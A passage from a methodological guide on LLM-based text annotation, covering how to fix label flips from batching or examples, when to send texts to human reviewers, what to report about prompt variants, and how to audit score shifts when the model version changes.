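The remedy depends on which change caused the flips. If batching caused them, Xie and Alanwar recommend giving ambiguous texts their own prompts and caching the codebook to limit the cost. The model's confidence doesn't reliably identify those texts, so it is simpler to give every text its own prompt if the team can afford it. Voting over shuffled batches removes too few flips to be a good substitute.

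If the examples caused the flips, the team should relabel those examples under the current codebook. If a new example improves many labels, the rule behind it probably belongs in the codebook. If only the order of the examples matters, the team can shuffle them separately for each comment. This prevents a single order from skewing the whole collection in the same direction, though it doesn't make individual labels more stable.

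Voting works better for variation in wording, though a vote over ten prompts, as in Liu's test, takes ten times as many model calls. The team should choose the wordings before it sees the labels they produce and, if there are only two possible labels, use an odd number of wordings to avoid ties.

Texts whose labels still disagree should go to human reviewers. Camuffo and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what will trigger human review or a redesign, such as a kappa below 0.4 between prompts or models. Two reviewers then label each text without seeing the model's answer, and settle any disagreement. If they often disagree too, the codebook probably needs another rule. People should also label a random sample of the stable texts, to find mistakes that all the prompts share and to correct the final results statistically.

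After changing the prompt, the team should repeat the test on new comments, because the new prompt might be stable only on the original 200.

### Fix the prompt and report every variant

The team should settle on its prompt before looking at the study's results, so that it can't pick the prompt that gives the answer it wanted. It can revise the prompt based on stability tests and human labels, but shouldn't do so to get a more interesting result.

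Many published studies leave out details that a reader would need to repeat the labelling. *OLAF* (2025), which proposes a framework for annotation in software engineering, notes that they often omit or underspecify the prompts, model versions and settings. A useful report would include:

- the full prompt, with its examples in their original order, and every variant tested
- the provider, exact model version, dates of use, temperature and batch size
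- the flip rate and net shift for each change, next to the noise from identical runs
- the share of unreadable answers and what the team did with them
- the rule for combining labels, and whether the team chose it in advance
- the number of texts that people reviewed, and how often they overturned the model's label

Most importantly, the report should give the study's main result under every variant, including those that failed the stability test. "The parties differed by 4 to 9 points across five wordings" is more useful to a reader than an average flip rate.

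### Test again when the model changes

A new model version can change the labels even if the prompt stays the same. To test for this, the team labels the same frozen texts with the old and new versions, then compares how often the labels differ between versions with how often they differ between repeated runs of each version. Such a change isn't label drift in the strict sense, because the model is no longer fixed.

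Sunkavalli tested five such changes on the Brazilian essays, and all five shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched versions between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its pupils wrote just as well. Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the shift, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models.

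Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Labels contain less information than scores, so testing them takes more texts. In the exact paired test, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, even if they all go the same way. Six flips are 30% of 20 comments but 3% of 200.

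An average can also miss the most serious failures. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. They propose an audit of about 200 model calls that checks for three kinds of change, in this order:

| What changed | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
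| Scores no longer separate good proposals from bad | Over half the scores are identical, or clearly good and bad proposals score almost the same | Don't use the new version |
| The ranking | The two versions' rankings agree less with each other than either does with its own repeat run | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Only the general level of the scores | More than 10% of proposals end up on the other side of the cut-off | Calibrate the new scores |

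If 95% of comments are harmless, a good model will label nearly all of them harmless, so uniform labels are not by themselves a warning sign. The frozen set should therefore include some clear cases of each label, which the team analyses separately from the random sample.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In an audit of 48 proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and 12.5% crossed the cut-off, so their rule required calibration. On a larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed. The small audit had found the right kind of change but underestimated its size. After calibration, 19% of the larger set still crossed.

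*OLAF* warns that providers' updates can change a model's behaviour under the same identifier, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* adds that older versions can be hard to recover. Camuffo and colleagues suggest repeating the check about every three months in long projects. Sunkavalli ran a check at the start, middle and end of data collection, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable between the Portuguese and English parts of the study.

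The team should therefore save the old version's labels for the frozen texts, including a repeat run, while it can still run that version. If the model changes halfway through a project, relabelling everything with the new version is safest. Otherwise, a difference between earlier and later texts might be due only to the switch.
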